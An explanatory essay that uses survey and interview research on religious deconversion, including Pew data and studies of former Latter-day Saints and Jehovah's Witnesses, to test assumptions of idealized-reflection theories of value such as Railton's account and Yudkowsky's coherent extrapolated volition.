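# What research on religious deconversion shows about idealized reflection on values

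## Losing a religion and imagining better-informed values: the two ideas

Deconversion is the loss of a religious faith. Besides changing their opinion about God, people who deconvert tend to stop practising, to judge right and wrong somewhat differently, and to leave a community that may include most of the people they know. Idealized reflection is an idea from moral philosophy in which one imagines that a person's knowledge and thinking have greatly improved, and asks what that person would then value. Several philosophers have proposed that what is good for someone depends on the answer, and one proposal in AI safety is that a powerful AI should act on it.

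Religious deconversion and idealized reflection have separate literatures. Nobody has undergone the full improvement that the philosophers imagine, but many people have lost a religion, and few other changes in adult life replace so many of a person's beliefs about the world. Research on these people can therefore test some of what theories of idealized reflection assume about how people respond to information and argument, though it cannot settle whether any religion is true.

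Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination, have long refused transfusions of donated blood on religious grounds. Suppose a Witness is bleeding heavily after an operation, and her doctors offer her red blood cells and tell her that she may die without them. She understands this and refuses, under no pressure from anyone. What would she want if she were fully informed?

Much depends on which information she lacks. She has the medical facts, but she does not know that the denomination's Governing Body will change the rule a few weeks later, on September 18. Since that date members have decided for themselves whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets, the four components that Humanists UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses to allow almost all blood transfusions* (2026) lists. The change covers donating as well as accepting, according to Jehovah’s Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides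 Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, and the position on whole blood has not changed. The official wording, which Jamaica Observer's *Jehovah’s Witnesses ease blood policy but maintain ban on whole-blood transfusions* (2026) quotes, makes the matter a "personal decision" for each Christian. Had the patient known about the change, she might have accepted the cells without giving up any belief about God. So the question of what she would want if better informed now arises inside the denomination too.

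A fully informed patient would also know whether there is a God who cares what she does with blood. If there is, she might learn that God wants her to refuse it, or that God never asked her to. If there isn't, she loses her reason for refusing, and it is much harder to say what she would want instead. She has arranged her life around pleasing God, and nobody can infer from that what she would care about without God.

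Medical ethicists have debated a narrower question, which is how well Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions reason from what they now believe. Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer hold that informed consent should rest on rational beliefs and that these Witnesses are being irrational. A reply, *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, goes through the scriptural and theological reasons that Witnesses give and disputes the charge. Full information is a stronger condition than good reasoning, because a person can reason well from false premises.

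### What a person would want

Philosophers call the general view idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a particular person, if and only if that person would have the right sort of attitude toward it (a desire, say, or a commitment) after some process of idealization, and it is valuable because the person would have that attitude. Idealizing subjectivists think that the idealized attitudes make the thing valuable for that person, and that there is no further fact about its value for those attitudes to match. If values instead existed independently of what anyone cares about, and a very well-informed person would notice them, idealized attitudes would be good evidence of value, as a good thermometer's reading is of the temperature. The view is attractive because it allows that people can be mistaken about what they should value without requiring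 belief in values that exist apart from all valuers.

Philosophers have defined the idealization in several ways. Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that a moral judgment is a claim about how any ideal observer who knows all the non-ethical facts would react. Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth thought a plausible description of this observer would in part describe God. Richard Brandt, in 1979, counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) defined a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and treated who "we" are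 and which conditions are ideal as further questions.

The proposal from AI safety is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

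CEV extends this idea from Fred's choice between two boxes to humanity's future. In Yudkowsky's formula, the AI is to act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster". Fred needs to know more to choose the right box. Thinking faster includes having time to find a better plan, such as another week, and also thinking more cleverly. The extrapolated people are also to be "more the people we wished we were". If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own, then killing Steve would not help Fred. They are also to have "grown up farther together", because people form their views in company, and a forecast of what someone would decide alone in a padded cell would leave that out. The rest of the formula limits the AI to matters on which the extrapolated wishes settle down and agree, and lets people's own wishes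 govern how they are extrapolated and interpreted. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one of 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote.

These clauses can conflict for a devout person. If her faith is false, knowing more would undermine it. Becoming more like the person she wishes she were might strengthen it, since she may wish she doubted less.

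The diamond example also makes the religious case look easier than it is. Fred wants a diamond both before and after he learns where it is, so the new fact corrects only his choice of means. The Witness is in the same position if she learns that God exists and does not mind transfusions, because she wanted to be faithful and was wrong about what faithfulness required. But if she learns that there is no God, she is like a Fred who finds that neither box holds a diamond. Choosing the other box would not have helped him, and his wish for a diamond does not determine what he should ask for next.

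Zhuang (2025) raises a related difficulty in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. The paper starts from Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton's analysis handles this case easily because Lonnie already wants to be healthy. Zhuang then asks about things that are good for someone in themselves, such as music for a man who has never cared about it. If the man's present desires explain what his informed self would choose, value depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If the explanation is that information would turn him into a music lover, it is unclear why that gives him any reason to go to a concert when he isn't one now. Similarly, one can ask why the tastes of the unbeliever she might become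 would give a believer any reason to act.

Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve contains a small deconversion. Fred belongs to a people who believe in celestial beings of pure energy, and he hopes to become one and be free of hatred. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he realized that the celestial beings are a myth. Researchers have to find out whether moral aspirations also grow in real people who lose a faith.

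Yudkowsky also grades extrapolations by distance. A short-distance extrapolation is one the person would readily accept once it was explained. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight, and at long distance, the present person could not understand it at all. The Witness who accepts red cells on hearing that her denomination now permits them is a short-distance case. Extrapolating the same woman to a contented atheist involves at least a medium distance. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky thinks, one should not act for a friend beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. He does not apply this rule unchanged to a powerful AI, because a machine that explained why a wish was disastrous and then granted it anyway would not help the person.

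### Stipulated knowledge and actual reflection

Writers on idealized reflection often treat two different things as one. The first is full information, which the theorist stipulates. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes an account that starts with the actual person, gives her accurate information about the world and about what each life open to her would be like, and lets the preferences she would then have determine what is good for her now. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In another, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

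The philosopher David Enoch argues that if desires make things good, as subjectivists believe, they have no reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people have. He compares this to replacing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, there would be nothing to fix. Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. The organizers cleanse people's palates between flavours and vary the order because they want each taster's preference to be a response to what the ice cream is actually like. They can do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. Sobel says the same reason supports giving people information about the lives they choose between.

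The answer works well for ice cream, but with religion, what an option is "actually like" depends partly on whether God exists, which is the question in dispute. Whether anyone is listening changes what a life of prayer is, even if it feels the same to the person praying. On a full information account, the fully informed person is stipulated to know the truth about God, whatever it is. Nobody needs to explain how she learned it or whether any human being could.

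A reflection procedure is a specified course of learning, thinking and discussion whose result nobody fixes in advance. Somebody must decide what the person will read and in what order, whom she will talk to, how long she has, and what counts as having finished. Ten years in a seminary and ten years in a physics department would be two such procedures, and their results may differ. Even the same books may lead her to different conclusions if she reads them in a different order, which philosophers call path dependence. It also matters who chooses the procedure. The Witness may trust prayer and Bible study with her congregation and distrust a reading list that an atheist drew up. If she chooses for herself, she might never encounter the strongest case against her faith. But it is hard to see why the outcome of a procedure that others impose and she rejects should count as her considered view.

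CEV contains both ideas. "Knew more" is close to a stipulation, at least in the diamond case, while "grown up farther together" describes a process that would take time and involve other people.

Evidence about real people bears directly only on reflection procedures. Even if everyone who ever studied philosophy became an atheist, or everyone became devout, that would not establish what a fully informed person would believe about God, because that depends on what is true, and everyone who studied might be wrong. But real people do reflect, in uncontrolled conditions. They learn some things and avoid others, among friends and relatives who have a stake in the outcome. Researchers can observe whether what people learn changes their views, whether the setting matters, and whether their views end up closer together than they began.

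The same research is indirectly useful to full information accounts. Even if a theorist grants, for the sake of argument, that full information would end a certain religious belief, the theorist still has to say what the person would then care about, and knowing that the belief is false does not settle that. People who have lost the belief are the nearest available evidence, but they are imperfect evidence because they may already have differed from those who stayed, long before they left. Social scientists call this a selection effect.

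### What counts as losing a religion

The usual starting point for a definition is Barbour, in *Versions of Deconversion*, a study from 1994 of autobiographies in which theologians, philosophers and other writers describe losing their faith. Streib and Keller (2004), in *The Variety of Deconversion Experiences*, set out the four features that Barbour found in most of these accounts:

- intellectual doubt about the truth of a system of beliefs, or denial of it;
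- moral criticism, in which the person rejects a religious group's whole way of life;
- emotional suffering, such as grief, guilt, loneliness or despair;
- disaffiliation from the community.

Streib and Keller compared this list with the sociologist Charles Glock's older scheme of five dimensions of religion. The list had nothing to match Glock's experiential dimension, so they added a fifth feature, the loss of specific religious experiences. A person may stop experiencing God, or stop feeling the trust or fear that once came with believing, and this can happen as early as any intellectual doubt. They also broadened Barbour's features. Moral criticism can mean rejecting particular rules or adopting a new standard of moral judgment. Disaffiliation can begin with missed meetings, well before a person gives up formal membership. Later psychologists have defined deconversion about as broadly.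 Sutton (2017), in *a look at deconversion testimony*, quotes a 2013 definition by Raymond Paloutzian and colleagues, who call it "an intense biographical change" with emotional, intellectual, social and moral sides.

Such a broad definition suits the lives it came from, but it makes it harder to study what happens to values when people lose their belief, because moral change is already part of the definition. If a researcher selects people who show all five features and then finds that their moral outlook has shifted, that finding is partly a result of the selection. To learn whether losing the belief altered their values, the researcher has to measure belief and values separately, preferably both before and after the loss of belief.

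Disaffiliation means ceasing to identify with a religion, whether or not one still believes in God. Philip Richter and Leslie Francis interviewed 27 people who had left British churches and then surveyed more than 400 others. Streib and Keller report that many of these leavers still believed in God, and claimed to experience God, without belonging to any church. In surveys, these believers often appear among the "nones", who describe themselves as atheist, agnostic or "nothing in particular". A none who prays every night has disaffiliated, and may have dropped many doctrines, but it would be a mistake to say she has lost her faith. Such people are not rare. Around 2002, according to research that Streib and Keller cite, between 15% and 20% of Americans described themselves as spiritual but not religious.

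The opposite case is the churchgoer who has stopped believing but still attends, perhaps for his wife's sake or because he likes the choir. A survey question about affiliation will miss him. The sociologist Eileen Barker described something similar in new religious movements. Some members who were once fully committed come to disagree with part of what the group believes and does. They consider leaving but stay on its margins, partly because the group still draws them and partly because outsiders have fixed expectations of what an apostate should be and say. (Researchers use "apostate" neutrally, for someone who grew up in a religion and no longer has one.) Streib and Keller treat this marginal position as a partial deconversion, or possibly as preparation for a full one.

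Switching means moving from one religion or church to another, and scholars disagree about whether it counts as deconversion. For Streib and Keller, a deconversion may lead to a new religious affiliation, to a faith without a church, or to no religion. Kovac (2024), in *Deconverted Hearts in a Deconverted Church*, applies the word to two people who left conservative evangelical Christianity for Churchome, a megachurch in Seattle and Los Angeles that caters to disenchanted evangelicals. They would hardly qualify under John Marriott's narrower definition, quoted in Patheos' *Losing my Religion* (2023), which involves rejecting Christian beliefs and disengaging from a Christian community. Both usages are defensible, but someone who exchanges one evangelical church for another still believes in God, so her experience is little guide to what people value without that belief. The informative cases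 for questions about idealized reflection are those in which people have lost the faith itself, and "deconversion" without qualification is best kept for them.

Doubt is often part of deconversion, but people can also live with it for decades and die as believers. Secularization, by contrast, is a decline in religious belief, practice or influence across a whole society, and it can happen without anyone deconverting. If each generation grows up less religious than the one before, the country becomes less religious as older people die, which demographers call cohort replacement. A national decline in belief in God is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

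### Three claims that evidence can test

Anyone who uses idealized reflection to argue about what believers would value has to show that more information would change their beliefs, and that this would change their values. If the conclusion is meant to guide action on behalf of many people, as in CEV, their values must also come to agree. Each step is partly a claim about human psychology, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true.

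**Information changes beliefs.** Suppose the Witness studied the history of her denomination, the medical literature on transfusion and the arguments for and against God's existence. She might change her mind, or she might find replies that satisfied her and become more confident in her beliefs. She might also keep her beliefs mainly because of the people she shares them with, in which case reading would make little difference. Finding that educated people are less religious would not show which of these possibilities is right, because people who seek out education may have been different to begin with.

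**Changed belief changes values.** A person who stops believing that God forbids something loses one reason for avoiding it. She may have other reasons, or she may still disapprove from habit and feeling, without a reason she could state. Yudkowsky's Fred still wishes to be rid of hatred after he loses his belief in the celestial beings. Other people might drop the morality along with the doctrine, or might have rejected the doctrine because they had already rejected its morality. In that last case, changed values would explain the changed belief, which is the reverse of the order the argument assumes.

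Philosophers use **convergence** to mean either that reflection leads different people to the same values or that it would lead one person to the same values by different routes. A shared loss of faith is not enough for convergence. A former Jehovah's Witness and a former Catholic may agree that neither church was right about God and still disagree about abortion or how much they owe to strangers. Even close agreement among people who have left religion would be ambiguous, since they may have been similar before they left. A better test would follow people who start from different faiths, give them the same material in different orders, and measure whether their values become more similar.

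## The reasons people give for leaving, and how far to trust them

One way to find out whether information changes religious belief is to ask people who left a religion why they left. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) did this for Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* In May 2025 they surveyed 8,937 US adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel. Of these, 2,277 had grown up in a religion and no longer identified with it. This group rated twelve possible reasons for leaving, from extremely important to not at all important.

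The most common reason was that they had stopped believing the religion's teachings, and 46% called this an extremely or very important reason for leaving. Next, at 38% each, were that the religion wasn't important in their lives and that they had gradually drifted away. The religion's teachings on social and political issues were rated this highly by 34%, and scandals involving clergy or other leaders by 32%. People could rate as many reasons highly as they liked, so these groups overlap.

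PRRI, another American polling organization, found loss of belief to be more common. In its *Unveiling the Exodus*, 56% of people who had changed their religion said they had stopped believing its teachings, and 30% cited negative teaching about LGBTQ people or bad treatment of them. Unlike Pew, PRRI also counted people who had moved between denominations, such as a Methodist who became a Baptist.

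Of Pew's leavers, 1,706 had become nones and 571 had joined a different religion, and the two groups gave different reasons for leaving. Among the nones, 51% said an important reason was that they had stopped believing. Among those who had joined another religion, 48% said they had felt called to the new faith and 45% said the old one had not met their spiritual needs. The contrast is easiest to see among former Catholics, because Pew had enough of them to compare the two groups directly.

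| Reason for leaving Catholicism (% rating it extremely or very important) | Now Protestant | Now a none |
|---|---|---|
| Spiritual needs not met | 52 | 26 |
| Felt called to a new faith | 49 | 4 |
| Stopped believing the teachings | 34 | 52 |
| Scandals involving clergy or leaders | 30 | 44 |
| Teachings on social and political issues | 26 | 42 |
| Gradually drifted away | 24 | 41 |
| Religion not important in their life | 20 | 45 |
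| Married someone of a different religion | 16 | 1 |

The former Catholics who became Protestants were mostly looking for something that Catholicism had not given them.

Pew also asked all nones, including those who grew up without a religion, why they don't have one now. The most common reason, rated extremely or very important by 78%, was that they can be moral without religion. Only 36% gave that rating to not believing in God or a higher power, and 46% said this mattered little or not at all, so the nones' answers can't be read as a count of people who lost their belief in God.

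### Triggers, reasons and causes

Pew's twelve items are of several kinds. Moving to a new community is an event, and unhappiness about how a religion treats women is an objection to it. "Drifted away" describes how someone left but not why. "Stopped believing" doesn't explain why the person stopped. Someone could choose that answer because she had studied the case against her church, or because her belief had faded after ten years of not attending.

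It helps to separate the trigger, the reason and the cause. A trigger is an event that starts the change. A reason is something the person thinks counts in favour of leaving. A cause is whatever made the difference between leaving and staying, whether or not the person is aware of it.

*Infected With Doubt*, Benjamin Knoll and Jana Riess's article on doubt among members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called Mormons, describes Zach, a 20-year-old who came home early from his mission because of an intestinal illness. New friends then told him things about church history that he hadn't known, including uncomfortable facts about the polygamy of the church's founder, Joseph Smith. He read further and found more problems. He prayed harder, kept reading the Book of Mormon, and went to the temple to ask God what to do. There he felt that he was supposed to leave the church,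 as clearly as he had once felt that the Book of Mormon was true. He now calls himself a "hopeful agnostic".

The trigger was what Zach's friends told him. His reasons included the polygamy, the historical inconsistencies, and what he took to be an answer to prayer. The cause is harder to identify. Learning the history might have had the same effect at any time in his life. Or it might have affected him only because his mission had ended badly and he had new friends, in which case he could have read the same books a few years earlier and stayed. Zach can't tell which is true by thinking back, because he lived through it only once.

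### Interviews and written accounts

In smaller studies, people explain their leaving in their own words. One of the best known is *Amazing Conversions* (1997), by the Canadian psychologists Bob Altemeyer and Bruce Hunsberger. They gave questionnaires to large numbers of university students and interviewed the few who came from very religious homes but had become unbelievers. These students mostly said they left because of doubts that had built up over years about whether the teachings were true. The researchers also interviewed students who had gone from little religion to strong faith, who more often talked about emotional needs and personal ties. The study's great advantage is that the questionnaires let the researchers find people who had never thought of telling their story to anyone. But the people interviewed were all students, and the researchers chose them because their change was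 so unusual.

Most other studies began with people who had already told their story or joined a group. *Explaining deconversion from Christianity* (Wright, Giovanelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed fifty accounts from an online community of former Christians. The writers described intellectual and theological problems, a feeling that God had failed them, and frustration with other Christians. They wrote mostly about what had pushed them out of Christianity and seldom mentioned non-Christians who had drawn them away.

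Perez and Vallières (2019), in *How Do Religious People Become Atheists?*, used thirty testimonies from former clergy and six interviews with atheists recruited through an advocacy group. The three parts of their model are reason and enquiry, moral criticism of religion, and personal development, in which people overcome their own problems. All the participants had changed gradually. The prominence of reasoning is unsurprising, since most of the sample were former clergy, whose work had included explaining doctrine.

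Adam (2009), in *‘Leaving the Fold’*, collected 98 narratives and 105 survey responses from people who had left fundamentalist religion (128 Christian, 75 Muslim). The narratives came from local participants, published anthologies and online archives. Adam found that many were torn between a community they wanted to stay in and teachings they could no longer accept. One wrote, "I got frustrated because I couldn't believe". They most often recalled friends and family as what had attracted them to their religion. Most left without knowing what they would do next.

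Some fundamentalists say that apostates invent intellectual difficulties to excuse an immoral life. Adam accepts that this may be true of some people but rejects it as a general explanation, because many of the accounts begin with doubts rather than a change in behaviour. The accounts support this conclusion as far as they go, but Adam defines apostates as people who left deliberately, often after years of thought, and distinguishes them from people on the margins who drifted away. Among Pew's nones, 42% said that drifting away was an important part of how they left, and a study like Adam's would include few of those who left only by drifting away.

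In the most recent of these studies, *Understanding Deconversion*, Murphy (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had left the Jehovah's Witnesses, the denomination of the patient who refused blood. Murphy found that intellectual doubts, social experiences and conflicts over identity had accumulated until they left, and that the process was usually slow and painful. If that is typical, a former Witness who names a single doctrine as her reason may be naming only the last of many things that bothered her.

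### Latter-day Saints who learned their church's history

Former Latter-day Saints are the nearest real case of people who "knew more", in Yudkowsky's phrase, and then stopped believing. Some of them learned as adults that Joseph Smith had married women who already had husbands, or why historians doubt his account of how he produced the church's scriptures. Believers and unbelievers can both look up much of this, unlike whether God exists. The church has published essays on several of the difficult topics.

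Three surveys have asked former members why they left or stopped believing. The earliest is Why Mormons Question's *Understanding Mormon Disbelief* (2012), which reports the answers of 3,086 people who had once believed that the Mormon church was the only true church and no longer did. Ceasing to believe the church's doctrine was a major factor for 74% of them, and losing belief as a result of studying church history was a major factor for 70%. Only 4% said the same of being offended by someone in the church. Respondents reported an average of 15 major factors.

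These respondents found the survey through social media and blogs about the church, and they were not typical members. About 70% had finished college, and 73% of the men had served full-time missions. The survey's own report does not claim that the sample is representative. The Open Stories Foundation, the organization behind the survey, also had an interest in the subject. Its *Why Mormons Question* lists supporting people in Mormon-related crises of faith as one of the foundation's aims. *Criticism of Mormonism/Books/Understanding Mormon Disbelief*, a response from FAIR, a group that defends the church, begins by identifying the sponsors.

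For the 2016 Next Mormons Survey, Riess and Knoll instead used a commercial online panel, whose members had not signed up out of any interest in religion. They asked about 540 former Mormons to choose their top three reasons for leaving from a list of around thirty. According to *Infected With Doubt*, 38% said that they could no longer reconcile their own values with the church's, 37% that they had stopped believing there was one true church, and 30% that they had felt judged or misunderstood. Riess concluded in Religion News Service's *Do Mormons leave the Church because they 'got offended'?* (2017) that personal and social reasons outranked specific historical and doctrinal ones. That conclusion depends partly on the researchers' decision to class both loss of belief in "one true church" and distrust of the church's leaders as personal or social reasons. Among Millennials, one of the two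 most common reasons was not trusting those leaders to tell the truth about controversial or historical issues.

The third survey, B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024), reached 1,183 former members. The foundation sent nearly 80,000 postcards to random households in counties where at least 15% of people are Latter-day Saints, and advertised on Facebook. History again ranked first. Religion News Service's *Who is leaving the LDS church?* (2024) lists the three leading reasons as the history of Joseph Smith, the Book of Mormon and issues of race.

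The samples also differed in how many people still believed in God. Religion News Service's *4 myths about ex-Mormons* (2019) gives the figure for the 2016 survey.

| Survey | How it found former members | Leading reasons | No belief in God, or agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Why Mormons Question | Links on church-themed blogs and social media | Doctrine, church history | 53% (atheist, agnostic or humanist) |
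| 2016, *Infected With Doubt* | Commercial online panel | Clash of values, no "one true church" | 14% |
| 2023, B. H. Roberts Foundation | Postcards and Facebook advertisements | Joseph Smith, Book of Mormon, race | 44% |

One likely explanation is that history matters most to former members who are still interested in the church. People who no longer think about it don't read blogs about it and may not answer a postcard about it. The B. H. Roberts Foundation warns that its survey missed those who have "moved on", who may be quite different. The 2012 survey also excluded anyone who had never firmly believed. The surveys asked different questions too. In 2016, someone with 15 major factors could name only three of them and might well have left out history.

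The 2012 respondents could also add comments, and their most common complaint was that the church had not been open about its past. One wrote that if the leaders had taught the truth about Joseph Smith from the beginning, "I never would have left". This is one person's guess, but if it is right, the decision to leave was path-dependent, because the same facts would have had a different effect if they had come earlier and from the church. The comment also shows that people who read this history may be learning both what Smith did in the nineteenth century and that people they trusted had not told them about it.

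Learning more about the church did not settle what these people believed about God. Only 27% of the 2012 respondents called losing their faith in God a major factor, and 86% of the former members in the 2016 survey still believed in God in some form, though some had doubts or believed in a "higher power". Some people who stopped believing in the church stayed in it. In the 2012 survey, 27% still attended at least every other week, and those who put more weight on studying history were somewhat more likely than other disbelievers to do so. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports that 878 of nearly 1,600 respondents to a second Next Mormons Survey were what Riess and Knoll call "liminals", who either take part regularly despite major doubts or believe without being active.

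### How far to trust the accounts

Josh Coates, one of the researchers on the 2023 survey, doubts that its question about reasons reveals why people left. He compares it to asking divorced couples why their marriages failed. He thinks the answers show only what former members "prefer to respond" when surveyed.

Memory is one problem. More than half of Pew's nones who had left a childhood religion said they left before they turned 18, so the older ones were explaining a decision they had made decades earlier. Their view of the past may also have changed. Alper and colleagues note that people who leave may look back on a religious childhood more negatively than people who stay. Even answers to simple questions about religion can change. When Pew asked people to confirm the current and childhood religions they had given three months earlier, 8% did not, although including them would not have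 changed the results much.

Exit stories also have conventions. In *Digital Irreligion*, Starr, Kauffman and Waldo (2019) studied a forum for former Christians whose members call their accounts "extimonies", after the testimonies that believers give in church. Someone who has read dozens of these before writing one has learned what such a story usually contains. It also makes a better story to say that you studied the sources and found them unconvincing than to say that you just stopped going to church.

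Former Latter-day Saints have a further motive to stress their intellectual reasons, because many believers assume that people leave after taking offence or because they want to sin. In a 2006 talk, for example, the church leader David Bednar described a member who had stayed away since an insulting comment in Sunday School. In the 2012 survey, only 4% said that wanting to do things the church considers sinful was a major factor, while in the 2016 survey a quarter put having done such things among their top reasons. The wording explains some of this gap, since shame or other members' judgment can drive away a person who didn't want to leave. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people who volunteer to explain their disbelief either had different reasons from other leavers or describe them differently.

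The people who interpret these accounts have preferences too. For *The Toughest Apologetic*, a master's thesis at an evangelical divinity school, Childress (2021) interviewed former Christians and concluded that they were looking for an escape rather than responding to new evidence. Many of them did describe guilt and the peace they felt once it was gone. But the thesis assumes that Christianity is true, which makes it hard to count anyone's doubts as well founded. A researcher who assumed that atheism is true could make the opposite mistake and notice only the arguments people gave for leaving.

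The most serious gap in the evidence on how information affects faith is the lack of a comparison with people who learned the same things and stayed. Suppose 1,000 members read the same critical history of their church and 50 lose their faith. All 50 could truthfully say that the history was their reason, and a survey of former members would find that 100% of these readers cited it. The result would be the same if 900 had lost their faith. The 2012 report acknowledges that it has no comparison with believers.

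*Infected With Doubt* asked current church members how troubling they found various issues. Among active members who believed most or all of the church's teachings, 20% were very troubled that Joseph Smith had been "sealed" (married for eternity) to more than one woman, and 25% were very troubled that some of these women already had husbands. Among members who found at least some of the teachings hard to believe, the figures were 50% and 57%. So a fair number of people know about the polygamy, dislike it, and still believe. The survey doesn't show whether the less troubled believers had found a good answer or had never heard the details.

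Marie, a 24-year-old whom Riess interviewed, had heard at least some of them. She now regards what she learned in her church's seminary classes as a "controlled narrative" that left out the more complicated history. She is still a strong member, and she gives those classes much of the credit. Zach went to seminary too. To find out why some people like them stay and others leave, researchers would need to start following members before they learn about the history and record both outcomes.

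Accounts of leaving are still good evidence of which considerations leavers endorse. This matters to an idealizing subjectivist, who wants to know what people would stand by after reflection as well as what would happen to them. Few leavers seem to say that they lost their faith because their friends did and that they wish they hadn't. When the 2016 survey made former members choose between two descriptions of how they felt after leaving, 93% chose "freedom, possibility, and relief" over "loss, anger, or grief". The choice was crude, but it suggests that most of them were content with having left.

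But they were judging it by the standards they had after leaving, and people who stay can endorse their reasons for staying just as sincerely. Daniel, another member in *Infected With Doubt*, watched six of his eight siblings leave, including his twin, and went through the church's teachings one by one to decide whether he still believed them. He stayed because he remembered times when he had felt the Holy Spirit. Many leavers report a clash of values with the church. If that clash came before their loss of belief, they may have been judging the church by different standards from Daniel's before they learned anything new about it.

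## When people leave, how long it takes and whether they return

Zach, who had left the Latter-day Saints by the age of 20, was not unusually young. Among Americans who had changed religion, Alper and colleagues found that 85% had done so by the age of 30, including 46% who had done so as children or teenagers. Those who went from a religion to none switched earliest, 53% before they turned 18 and another 36% before they turned 30. These figures slightly overstate how early people switch, because they include people under 30, who haven't yet had the chance to switch later. But adults of 65 and over were also far more likely to say that they switched before 30 than after.

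Most Americans have not switched. In Pew's larger survey of 36,908 adults, from 2023 and 2024, 56% still identified with their childhood religion, 9% grew up without a religion and still had none, and 35% had changed. Of all adults, 20% went from a religion to none, 10% from one religion to another, and 3% from none to a religion. The share who still identify with their childhood religion varies by religion. It is 82% for people raised Hindu, 57% for those raised Catholic and 54% for those raised as Latter-day Saints. *The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than a third of people who grew up as Jehovah's Witnesses had no religion in 2014. This review comes from an institute at Brigham Young University that aims to strengthen religion, and it presents leaving mostly as a loss.

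These ages limit how well leaving represents careful reflection. A 16-year-old can think hard about God, but most leavers decide before they have the time, knowledge and independence that philosophers assume an idealized person has. People who keep their childhood religion may have had no more of these when they settled on it.

### How long an exit takes

A survey respondent who says she left at 17 is usually giving the date when a longer process ended. In one study that Cranney and colleagues describe, researchers followed about 489 adolescents from age 12 to 19. The adolescents attended services a little less than once a month on average at 12, and only a few times a year at 19. This suggests that they withdrew gradually, but the average would also fall smoothly if each teenager stopped abruptly at a different age.

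The gradual departures in Perez and Vallières's and Murphy's studies suggest that many exits are slow. But a typical length in years would be hard to define, because a person looking back has to choose when her departure began. She might choose the first awkward question in Sunday school or the first week she stayed home, which could be ten years apart.

Interviewing the same people again reduces this problem, because researchers can compare a later account with an earlier one. Between 2003 and 2005, Heinz Streib's team interviewed 272 people in Germany and the United States, including the 100 deconverts who were the study's focus. More than ten years later they interviewed 45 of the 272 again, as Bielefeld University's *New Book* reports. The interview has 25 questions and can last two hours. Interviewers ask people to divide their lives into chapters, to name the values that matter to them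 now, and to say how religious disagreements can be resolved. The team concluded that the causes and consequences of deconversion unfold slowly over many years. One of the four kinds of story they identified is the "life-long quest", with late revisions.

Gudrun and Werner, a married couple in this research, were former Jehovah's Witnesses. By 2003, decades after leaving, they were attending a charismatic church. Ten years later they had left that church too, according to John Templeton Foundation's *Faith Journeys Are Fluid*, but they still read the Bible on their own, and Gudrun went to a women's Bible study. They had left two religious groups without losing their faith. A researcher's conclusion from meeting them only once would have depended heavily on the year.

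The project now has a third round of interviews, and *Faith in Development* (Streib and Hood, 2024) presents findings from two decades of research. In *How Religious Styles Develop*, Streib, Chen and colleagues sort people into four types by how they hold their worldview, from strong attachment to their own group to openness toward other religions. Before the team analysed the third round, they predicted that 40% to 50% of participants would keep the same type at every interview and that the rest would move up or down this scale. Movement in both directions would count against an older theory that faith develops through fixed stages in one direction.

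The people who agreed to a second interview, about a sixth of the original group, may also be unusual, since people who have stopped caring about religion have little reason to discuss it for two hours. About 70% of everyone the team interviewed twice, including participants from a later study, had some higher education.

### Coming back

In the 1980s, sociologists thought most people who left a religion would eventually return. Cranney and colleagues collect four later American estimates of the share who return, which are much lower.

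| Participants | What counted as leaving | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15,000 adolescents, followed into early adulthood | Falling from high or moderate religiosity to low | 17.4% |
| About 1,300 young people in Utah and Arizona | Ceasing to identify with a religion | 19% |
| Over 3,000 teenagers, followed from 2002 to 2013 | Leaving religion | 20%, counting only those who stayed |
| 2,030 adults, looking back in 2023 | Leaving the religion they grew up in | 27% |

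The estimates are similar, but they measure different things. Someone in the first study could count as having left while still calling herself a Baptist. The Utah and Arizona figure is based on very few people, since only about 10% of the religious participants left. That is roughly 110 people, of whom about 20 returned. In the third study, 40% of the teenagers who had left were religious again by the next round, but only about half of those were still religious in the round after that. The return rate was therefore 40% at the first of these rounds and about 20% at the second.

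The first three studies also end in early adulthood, so they miss people who return at 50. The fourth includes older adults but relies on their memories. Cranney and colleagues add that about one in five American Catholics had left the church for a while and come back, which they call a very similar return rate. But this figure measures something different, because it is a share of the people now in the church and doesn't show how many of those who left are still outside.

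Parents of school-age children are among the most likely to return. They may want religious teaching for their children, friends in the congregation, or practical help such as babysitting. These can be good reasons for going to church, but they are not new evidence about whether God exists. Suppose a woman leaves at 19 and comes back at 35 with two children. She now knows what raising children is like, but she may also be tired and need help with them. It is not obvious which decision is closer to what she would want on reflection.

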